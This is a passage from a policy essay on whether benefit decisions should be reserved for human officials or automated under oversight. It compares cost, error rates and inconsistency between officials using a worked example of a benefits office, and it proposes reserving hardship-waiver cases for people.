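Human decisions can also be expensive and slow. In the imaginary benefits office, having officials decide all 10,000 files would cost €80,000 a month at €40 an hour, compared with €5,000 for oversight. If the office could not hire more staff, more than 9,000 claimants would still be waiting at the end of the first month. Coglianese notes that some people already wait years for decisions from human officials.

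The office might also pay more for worse results. Suppose officials decide 3% of the files wrongly and the program only 1%. A reserve would then cause 200 extra wrong decisions a month. The office would find it hard to tell those 200 people that it had respected their dignity, especially if the law allowed only one right answer and the program would have found it.

Officials also disagree with one another. Suppose one officer waives the debt in 60 of 100 hardship cases, and a stricter colleague would waive it in only 30 of the same cases. For at least 30 families, the outcome then depends on which officer opens their file. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers*, suggests that AI could reduce this kind of inconsistency, but warns that opaque systems threaten the principle that authorities should judge people individually.

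Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* describes the choice between human and machine decisions as one between noise, where people treat similar cases differently, and rigidity, where machines treat different cases alike. It predicts that human intervention will eventually make some public services worse. It proposes that people choose the ethical principles for distributing benefits and that machines apply them.

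That division of work suits benefits with clear criteria. It suits hardship cases less well, because officials often work out what the principle should be only when they meet a family that does not fit it. An office can also make decisions more consistent without automating them. It could publish past decisions, or use a program to alert an officer who has refused a family much like one a colleague helped. The officer would still decide, but would have to explain the difference.

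### When oversight could replace a reserve

If only accuracy, cost and consistency matter, good oversight can replace a reserve wherever oversight produces better results. A legislature would then want evidence about the program, regular checks with planted errors and a quick way to correct mistakes, but it would have no reason to care that nobody opened 9,500 of the files.

If it matters in itself that a person decides, no amount of oversight is enough, because those 9,500 decisions, however accurate, would still not have been made by a person.

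A legislature can reserve some decisions for people without reserving all of them. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 files include a request for a hardship waiver, and each takes an official 20 minutes. Reserving only those would take about 67 hours a month and cost under €2,700. The program could decide the other 9,800 under supervision, and families in hardship could still try to persuade an official.
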